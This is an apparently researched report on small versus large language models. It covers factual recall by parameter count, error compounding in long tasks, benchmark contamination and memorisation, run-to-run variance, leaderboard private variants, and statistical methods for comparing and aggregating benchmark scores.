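Models store less knowledge under conditions closer to those of real training. When each fact appeared only 100 times in the training text, a model stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the text was also useless, it stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without that text. Marking the useful text with a special token raised this to half, so better data preparation could recover some of the capacity.

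Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a model's weights to 8 bits did not reduce how much knowledge it could store, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. For a 7B model, that is about 0.6 GB of knowledge instead of 1.75 GB. They tested one compression method, and newer ones may lose less. But many people run 4-bit models on their laptops, and reasoning tests could easily miss this loss of knowledge.

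### Factual recall by model size

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested real models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. The questions ask, for example, when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models:

accuracy in % ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

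Each tenfold increase in size thus adds about 16 points. The line gives 38% for a 7B model, which fits the scores of the nearest Gemma models:

| Model | Total parameters | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 46.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 47.0% |
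| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | not published | 82.6% |

The gap between small and large models is almost entirely in less familiar facts. Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 98% of the easiest questions, 79% at the next level, 26% at the third and 7% at the fourth. GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 96% at all four levels. The overall score weights the levels equally, so someone who mostly asks about well-known things would notice a much smaller difference.

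DeepSeek's 800,000 samples taught the distilled 32B model much of R1's approach to mathematics but little of R1's factual knowledge. The model scored only 7 points below R1 on AIME 2024 but 27 points below it on these factual questions, where it was also slightly below the fitted line for its size.

Newer models don't answer noticeably more factual questions correctly than older models of the same size. In 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Even the top of that interval, 0.33 points a month, would add only 4 points in a year, about as much as making a model 1.8 times as large. Other abilities can improve much more between generations. Gemma 4 31B scored far higher than Gemma 3 27B on the Artificial Analysis index but only half a point higher on the factual questions.

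Bojie Li's study is a single-author preprint, and its scoring makes cautious models appear to know less, because "I don't know" earns no more credit than a wrong answer. Individual models can also fall far from the study's trend line. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored as well as a typical model with 1.5 trillion, so good training can make up for a considerable difference in size. But the separate SimpleQA results for OpenAI's open models also show a strong effect of size, which makes the general pattern more credible.

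### What a search tool can repair

A search tool gives a model the text of a relevant page, so the model only has to find the fact there. This should help most with obscure facts, where small models are weakest. Bojie Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which looking facts up worked where the models' own memory failed. On a question such as what year a bridge opened, a 7B model with a good search engine could plausibly beat a much larger model without one.

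The model first has to detect that it needs to search, and models often fail to. In Bojie Li's tests, they gave a wrong year for 37–47% of questions about when something was founded or opened, because any plausible year looks like an answer. Small models' strongly negative scores on AA-Omniscience, which penalises invented answers, suggest that this is a serious problem for them. A developer can reduce it by making the model search before every factual answer, but this slows the model and uses more memory.

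Search also helps less when the model doesn't know what to look for. A chemistry problem may depend on a reaction that the question never mentions, and a model that never learned about it may not search for it. GPQA's questions are meant to be difficult for non-experts even with web access.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts two explanations for the failures of small reasoning models. They may be bad at noticing and correcting a wrong line of thought, or they may lack the information they need. More thinking can help a model correct its reasoning or retrieve a half-remembered fact, but it can't supply information the model never stored. On factual questions, Bojie Li found that switching on reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, with no benefit on the most obscure questions.

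### Why small errors matter in long tasks

In a long task, a small difference in reliability can become a large difference in results. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
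| 97% | 74% | 22% | 5% |

Models with 99% and 97% reliability per step would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but on a 50-step task the better one succeeds nearly three times as often. The same effect can help a small model. If distillation cuts its errors from 3% to 1% per step, it can complete 69-step tasks half the time, up from 23-step tasks.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them, but neither assumption is quite true. A model that runs its own program can see an error message and try again. If a model makes an error on 3% of steps but fixes two out of three, only 1% of steps end in failure, and its success rate on a 50-step task rises to 61%.

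Errors also tend to cluster in tasks that are hard for a model. Suppose it is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 95% reliable on the other half. It would complete about 51% of 50-step tasks, while its average reliability would imply only 27%.

Results by model size don't settle whether small models are especially bad at long tasks. Qwen3.5 27B scores higher than GPT-5 at medium effort on agent tasks, which is a good sign for models that fit on a gaming card, but there is less evidence for the 7B class. If a customer-service task in τ²-bench took 20 steps that all had to go right, Gemma 4 E4B's average score of 42% would correspond to about 96% reliability per step. To score 80%, it would need almost 99% reliability per step, which means eliminating about three-quarters of its per-step errors.

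GLM-5.2, which is far too large for a home computer, also trailed by more on long cyber tasks than on short ones, so size isn't the only factor. A distilled model may have further difficulty if all its training examples come from successful attempts, because those examples contain few of the mistakes it will make and little about how to recover from them.

### Which capabilities shrink well

Bojie Li also estimated how fast open models of a fixed size have improved on standard benchmarks. The factual tests use the same method, so the rates show which capabilities developers have managed to fit into fewer parameters:

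| Test | Gain at a fixed size, in points per month |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 0.6 |
| Li's factual questions | 0.1 |
| SimpleQA | 0.03 |

Scores improved fastest on the tests that reward reasoning and hardly improved on the purely factual ones. The exact rates are less reliable than the order of the tests, because developers supplied the scores for every test except Li's own, and only ten models had a SimpleQA score. Reasoning models also arrived during this period, bringing a large improvement that may not happen again at the same speed.

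Together with the training experiments, this is good evidence that the ability to solve contest mathematics and other problems with checkable answers transfers well to small models. Conversational style also transfers well, as does skill at narrow jobs for which a developer can collect many correct examples. Small models have improved a great deal at science questions and programming too, but DeepSeek's 7B student model remained well behind its 32B one on both. Knowledge of obscure facts transfers worst. A search tool can make up for some of that, especially when the user asks for one specific fact.

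Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of how much knowledge 7B models could store is the strongest reason to doubt that they will always store so little. A developer who selected facts carefully and repeated them often enough in training might produce a 7B model that recalls far more facts than any in Bojie Li's data. That would probably leave less capacity for other skills, and nearly three years of releases show no general move in that direction.

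## What happens when small models are retested

The training experiments measure small models mostly by benchmark scores, so their conclusions depend on how reliable those scores are. A score can overstate a model's ability for three main reasons, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | How it raises the score | How an audit detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contained test questions or close copies of them | Write new questions of equal difficulty, or check whether the model can complete a test question from its opening words |
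| Tuning to the test | The developer chose training data or a model version because it raised this score | Run tests that the developer did not report, or count the versions it tried |
| A lucky run | Random choices during the test happened to favour the model | Repeat the test many times with fixed settings |

### New questions for an old test

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021, so any later model may have trained on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, measured the effect by writing a similar test and keeping it private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). For each new problem, the company's annotators looked at three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and wrote another without using a language model. A second annotator then solved the problem without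 seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed this and later checks.

A lower score on the new problems shows that the old score was inflated only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People who tried to pick out one new problem among four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

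The group tested about 60 models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows some of them, with scores in percent. The last column gives the change under a second prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | New questions | Change | Change with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
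| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | 11.1 | 11.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |

For a model that scores around 50%, chance alone could produce a change of up to about 4 points. The drops of Yi, Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 8B under the first prompt are larger than that, but Llama's drop under the second prompt is not.

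These drops are large enough to change how two models compare. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct almost equalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 75.2% to its 76.0%. On the new questions, Llama scored 69.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.0%. But Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, was still level with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the new questions. With the second prompt, Llama was within a point of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-3-mini was 4 points ahead.

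Even the models with large drops could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2, another small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still answered half of the new questions correctly. Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times as large, answered 54% correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drops. Models usually give a higher probability to text they have trained on, so the researchers compared the probability each model gave to the GSM8K questions with its drop on the new ones. The two were only moderately related, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the old questions a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that information about correct solutions reached it indirectly, through the model that scored its reasoning during training. They add that developers may have collected training data similar to GSM8K, or kept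 whichever version of a model scored best on it. A drop on new questions therefore shows that the old score was too high, but not whether contamination or tuning raised it.

### Copies that filters miss

Developers often try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for identical strings of words or characters. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination. A paraphrase easily gets past such a filter. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much this could matter. They had a language model rewrite every question in a test until the string search no longer flagged it, then trained 7B and 13B Llama models on the rewritten questions and answers.

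The 13B model's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, where it roughly matched GPT-4. A 13B version of CodeLlama, Meta's programming model, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on questions translated into Chinese also greatly raised the MMLU scores.

This contamination was deliberate and extreme, since the MMLU models were trained on the rewritten test 16 times over. The experiment shows that contamination can inflate a small model's score, but not how often it does. To find copies in real training data, Yang and colleagues searched for the passages closest in meaning to each test question and asked GPT-4 whether they were the same problem. In two large public collections of training text, they found matches for 8–18% of the HumanEval problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5, contained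 rephrased versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems. This matters for distillation because a teacher model may write near-copies of test questions into the student's training data without anyone intending it.

### Finishing a question from its first words

Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, but they can test what the model has memorised. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave 7B and 8B models the first 60% of a mathematics question and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word. Most tests in the table are sets of competition problems. MATH-500 is a public selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

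| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The last three rows make the result convincing. Qwen completed no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. If it were simply good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should have completed some. Minerva Math is older than Qwen2.5, yet the models could hardly complete any of it, so not every public test had the problem.

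Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only 60% of the text, compared with 15.0% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the complete questions, the two models scored 72.2% and 43.6%. The Llama model without chat training answered only 2.4% of the shortened questions correctly, but comparing Qwen with that model exaggerates the difference, because with these settings it answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly.

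These results are relevant to DeepSeek's distilled 7B model because DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model's 92.8% on MATH is therefore weak evidence of what a small model can learn from a teacher. The completion test doesn't measure how much of that score came from memory, since a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorised.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3, the next generation. When given 60% of each MATH-500 question, the base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32.0% of the questions word for word, while the chat version completed only 5.8%. Chat training can hide memorisation, so an auditor who tested only the chat version might have missed most of it.

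### The dispute over random rewards

The same Qwen models were central to a dispute about reinforcement learning. Earlier in 2025, *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when its answers were rewarded at random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, got the same result, and tested two explanations. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helps, or the rewards might make it easier for the model to retrieve memorised answers.

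The researchers separated the two with arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. A program combined whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes into random expressions of 1 to 20 steps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved its results until they passed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards did not reliably improve them.

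Part of the original gain was recovery from an unfavourable prompt format rather than learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when given the plain question, but 50.6% when the researchers added the markers that normally frame a chat. Shao and colleagues had instead proposed that random rewards bring out the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in program code. The arithmetic test is evidence against general mathematical strength as the explanation, but it doesn't fully rule out such habits, because long sums require different skills from competition problems.

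Qwen was also better than Llama at the new problems. When trained with correct rewards, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never scored higher than the best of its 16 attempts before training. So the Qwen model had memorised much of MATH-500 and was also good at mathematics for its size.

### How much a score moves between runs

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports results for nine reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, each run with 20 different seeds. Scores varied across seeds by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40.

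The researchers then changed one setting at a time:

- **Temperature**, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, moved average scores by up to 15 points.
- **Top-p**, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens, moved them by up to 8 points.
- **Hardware** moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 points for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, across five computer clusters.
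- **The harness** usually made a difference of 1–2 points, but one 7B model scored 22.2% with one harness and 17.7% with another.
- **Prompts and output limits** also mattered. Models with chat training scored lower without their usual chat format, and reasoning models lost points when a limit cut off long answers.

The wrong format can hide most of a model's ability, because an automatic marker counts even a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected place. In the GSM8K retest, DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model scored 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second.

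Seeds alone can produce what looks like a breakthrough. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8 ≈ 36.1%

A developer who ran the unchanged model ten times and published only the best result could therefore report a gain of about 7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its own figures, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain its student models' scores.

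### Which claimed improvements survived

The group then retested published models under one set of conditions, using ten seeds for AIME and the best settings for each model. AIME 2025 is a useful check because it took place after all the starting models were released. The table shows the change from each starting model, in percentage points.

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
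| Open-RS1 (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Light-R1 (7B) | Reinforcement learning | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| LIMR (7B) | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | Distillation | +18.2 | +18.7 |

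The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10–15 points on several tests, but the retest showed no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, while LIMR and Oat-Zero improved only on the 2024 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, or learning the particular test instead of the general skill. LIMR and Oat-Zero both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions word for word, so memorization may explain some of their gains.

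Distillation gave the best results overall. OpenThinker and other 7B models that learned from larger models' reasoning improved about as much on the newer contest as on the older one. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model also did reasonably well, scoring 52.3% on AIME 2024, close to the 55.5% DeepSeek reported, and 39.0% on AIME 2025. The drop could come from contamination of the 2024 questions, harder questions in 2025, or both. But 39% on a contest held after the model's release is still far above the 9.3% that GPT-4o scored on AIME 2024. The retest thus supports the view that small models can learn mathematical reasoning from large ones, but it lowers the estimate of how much they learn.

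### Tuning and private variants

The results for OpenThinker2, a later 7B model, show why auditors should also run tests that the developer did not report. It beat the first OpenThinker by 22 points on AIME 2024 and 15 on AIME 2025. But the announcement left out MATH-500, where the score fell from 88.3% to 81.6%, and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, where it fell from 55.6% to 46.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers chose training data to suit the tests they reported. OpenThinker2 still solved many more problems from a recent contest than its predecessor, so it probably gained some real skill.

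A developer can also tune to a test by submitting many versions and publishing the best score. On the voting site LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, some companies could test unreleased models privately and choose which score to make public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants in the first three months of 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

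To measure the advantage, the group submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the 32B model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only be due to chance. The 38-point gap probably combines chance with a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

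Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of choosing the best of many variants, but their figures conflict. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the detailed description gives about 50 points from 20. The scores of the identical copies allow a rough check. Each had a margin of error of about 21 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11 if that was the usual 95% margin. The best of 27 identical models would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean:

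2.0 × 11 ≈ 22 points

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gained 80 points a year on LM Arena, so luck alone could raise a score by as much as about three months of progress. The advantage would be larger if the variants really differed. Meta's gain is unknown because its private variants' scores are not public.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reasons to test models before release. Choosing a version that people prefer can also produce a better product. But the published score doesn't show how many versions were tested, so the group asked the leaderboard's operators to publish every score and limit the number of private variants. In a policy published in December 2024, the operators had promised to show models to voters at consistent rates, but the group found large differences afterwards. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on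 the leaderboard and had complained to the operators about how rarely voters saw those models.

Access to visitors' questions was uneven too. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In one experiment, the group raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

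Large companies had the best opportunities to tune their models for LM Arena. That may help explain why Epoch AI found its longest lag for small open models there, since inflated scores for closed models could account for some of the lag.

### Are small models inflated more than large ones?

People often assume that small models lose more than large ones when retested on new questions, and the GSM8K retest gives this some support. The 14 models with 7B or 8B in their names lost an average of 2.7 points, and the six 70B models lost 2.0. With the second prompt, the losses were 2.6 and 0.7 points. Models from the same family allow a better comparison, because they usually share much of their training data. The table shows the loss in points with each prompt. A minus sign means the model did better on the new questions.

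| Family | 7B or 8B, first / second prompt | 70B, first / second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 6.2 / 2.3 | 1.4 / 0.8 |
| Llama 3 base | 5.4 / 1.3 | 1.1 / −3.4 |
| Xwin-Math | 6.0 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 0.5 |
| Llama 2 base | 2.5 / 1.4 | 0.8 / −1.3 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 0.7 / 2.2 | 2.6 / 4.0 |
| CodeLlama base | −0.7 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 3.7 |

The smaller model lost more in four of the six pairs, whichever prompt the researchers used. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, and the pairs come from only a few developers.

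A larger loss does not mean that the small model memorised more. Suppose that a model could solve a share *a* of the questions without having seen them, and that memory supplies correct answers to a share *m* of the rest. Then:

score = a + m(1 − a)

inflation = m(1 − a)

If *m* is 20%, a model that can solve half of the questions gains 10 points from memory, while one that can solve 90% gains only 2 because it has fewer wrong answers to correct.

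For Llama 3 Instruct, the retest implies that *m* was about 20% for the 8B model and 14% for the 70B model. With an *m* of 14%, the 8B model would still have lost over 4 points on the new questions. For Xwin-Math, the first-prompt results imply an *m* of 12% for the 7B model and 15% for the 70B model, so the larger model may have memorised a greater share and still lost fewer points.

Larger models do tend to memorise more. After seeing 60% of a MATH-500 question, the Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters completed 21.8% word for word, the 8B model 32.0% and the 14B model 43.6%. The Llama models that Berkeley trained on rephrased tests show the same pattern:

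| Test | Model size | Before | After | Points gained | Implied *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 | 72.1 | 84% |
| | 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | 66.6 | 93% |
| MMLU | 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 | 36.7 | 67% |
| | 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 31.1 | 69% |
| HumanEval | 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 | 34.8 | 52% |
| | 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 45.1 | 70% |

The 13B model had the higher *m* on all three tests. It still gained fewer points than the 7B model on GSM8K and MMLU, where it had started well ahead. On HumanEval, the two started with almost the same score, and the 13B model gained more.

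Contamination is therefore likely to favour small models on tests where large models already score near the maximum, which are also the tests where developers can most easily claim that a small model matches a large one. On a hard test where neither model scores near the maximum, contamination may inflate the larger model's score more. CodeLlama fits this pattern, since even its 70B version solved only about half of the new school problems.

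How much luck affects a score depends mainly on the number of questions and runs, though a model that solves nearly every problem has less room to vary than one that solves a third. The idea that small models are tuned to benchmarks more than large ones remains mostly an assumption. Epoch AI considers developers of small open models more likely to optimise for benchmarks, but the private variants on LM Arena came mostly from large companies. The best open models of any size also trail frontier models by more on private tests than on public ones.

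## Comparing models across many benchmarks

Fresh questions and repeated runs make individual scores more reliable. To judge whether a small model equals a large one, a reader also needs to know how large a score difference must be to be meaningful, and how to combine results from tests as different as a mathematics contest and a set of factual questions.

### How precise one score is

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions its writers could have asked. Another sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly:

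standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves half of AIME's 30 problems:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 15 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate between 32% and 68%.

Running the test again helps, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two kinds of luck: which questions are in the test, and how the model happens to answer each of them. If the model answers every question K times, the square of the standard error is

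(variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

Miller works through a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between repeated answers to the same question averages 1/6. With those values, a 30-problem contest gives:

| Runs | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
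| 10 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 |

Even averaging 64 runs, as DeepSeek did, would leave an error of more than 5 points, because only new problems can remove the luck in the choice of problems. That luck matters for any claim about mathematics in general, but not for measuring how well a model does on one particular contest.

A tester who treats ten runs of 30 problems as 300 independent answers will get a standard error of 2.9 points, half the correct figure. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent. In one of his examples, lowering it makes a model always right on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

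The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions in only 588 groups. When Miller allowed for the grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, so DROP is only about as informative as

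9,622 / 3.05² ≈ 1,030 independent questions

By the same calculation MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, is worth about 700 questions instead of 2,500.

### Two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, a tester can compare them question by question instead of comparing their totals. Suppose that a large and a small model each answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond once, with these invented results:

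| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 142 | 6 |
| Small model wrong | 18 | 32 |

The large model scores 80.8% and the small one 74.7%, a lead of 6.1 points. Calculated from the two totals alone, the standard error of that lead is 4.2 points and the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to +14.2, so the small model could be slightly better.

But the models agree on 174 questions, which say nothing about which is better. The paired standard error depends on the 24 where they disagree:

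√((24/198 − 0.061²) / 198) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

The interval now runs from 1.3 to 10.8 points, so the large model's lead is unlikely to be luck. Miller recommends paired comparison wherever possible, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and pairing adds precision without more test questions. It requires the result for each question, though, and developers usually publish only totals.

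Even a paired comparison misses modest differences on short tests. Miller calculates the smallest true difference that a test of 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. He gives 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten, but he subtracts too little for the correlation between the two models. With the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. By either calculation, a single run of GPQA Diamond can easily miss a gap of 10 points.

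Short tests are a particular problem for claims that two models are equal, because they can easily find "no significant difference" between models that do differ. To show that two models are equal, a developer needs a narrow confidence interval around zero for the difference in their scores. Under Miller's assumptions, an interval of 3 points either way requires about 1,800 questions if each model answers each question once, or about 360 if each answers many times.

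Counting wins without considering how precisely each lead is measured can reverse a conclusion. In another of Miller's examples, an invented model called Dreadnought beats its rival Galleon on two of three tests. It leads by 3.1 points on 164 programming problems and by 2.7 points on MGSM, but both intervals include zero. Galleon leads the third test by only 2.5 points, but that test has 5,000 mathematics problems and the interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8, so Galleon's lead is the only one that chance doesn't easily explain.

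### Averages, win rates and ratings

The simplest way to combine tests is to average the scores. This assumes that a point is worth the same on every test, which is rarely true. A move from 95% to 98% removes more than half of a model's errors, while a move from 25% to 28% on four-option questions may be nothing but guessing. Testers can correct for guessing by rescaling:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

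Llama 3.1 8B's 26% on GPQA Diamond then becomes about 1%. Even after this correction, tests with widely spread scores affect the ranking most. If models score between 88% and 93% on one test and between 10% and 70% on another, the second almost entirely determines the ranking.

Missing results can badly distort an average. A model with scores of 90%, 60% and 15% averages 55%. If its developer leaves out the hardest test, the average rises to 75%. A developer can also add several similar tests that suit the model, which gives one skill more weight without changing any score.

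A win rate is the share of other models that a given model beats on each test, averaged across the tests. It avoids comparing points on different scales, but it counts a win by 0.1 points as much as a win by 30. HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, made this method well known.

The result also depends on which rivals are in the pool. Here are invented scores for four models:

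| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 74 | 50 | 68.7 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 60 | 70.7 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 56 | 57.0 |
| D | 58 | 50 | 53 | 53.7 |

If only A and B are in the pool, A wins two tests out of three, so its win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. With C and D added, A beats all three rivals on the first two tests and none on the third, so its win rate is still 67%. B beats two rivals on each of the first two tests and all three on the last, which gives it

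(2/3 + 2/3 + 3/3) / 3 ≈ 78%

B is now ahead, although neither model's scores have changed. A developer can exploit this by choosing which models to compare against. A 7B model's high win rate against other 7B models doesn't show how close it is to the frontier. Missing results cause a similar problem, because a model that skips a test avoids any losses to the strong models that took it.

Head-to-head ratings, such as those on the voting site LM Arena, give each model a number R and predict the outcome of a comparison from the difference:

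chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Ratings don't require comparing every pair of models directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each rating gap is 100 points, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. This works if one kind of strength decides every comparison. It can fail if, say, A wins on accuracy and C wins on friendliness, in which case a model's rating depends partly on which models it was compared with.

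Ratings also depend on the voters and their questions. If most visitors ask for things that every model does well, a small model will often win or tie, and its rating will reflect everyday chat more than difficult work. A model's style can also raise its rating, and so can testing many private variants. However, Miller credits LM Arena with popularising confidence intervals at a time when ordinary question-and-answer tests rarely had them.

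### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. It treats ability as latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and researchers have to infer it from scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version. They start from the idea that a model's score rises roughly in proportion to its capability, except that it can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, does this smoothly:

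expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%, and the slope α determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

Solving for the part in brackets gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

If two models take the same test, subtracting one equation from the other removes D, so their scores and the slope give the gap in capability. In the same way, one model's scores on two tests give the difference in difficulty. A chain of such overlaps can link models that have never taken the same test. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table.

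The formula also shows which tests can separate two models. For example, one model might have a capability of 140 and another 150, a gap of eight or nine months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The slope is 0.1 on every test. The last column shows the expected difference in scores divided by its unpaired standard error on a test of 198 questions.

| Test difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
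|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 95% | 98% | 3 | 1.7 |
| 145 | 38% | 62% | 24 | 5.0 |
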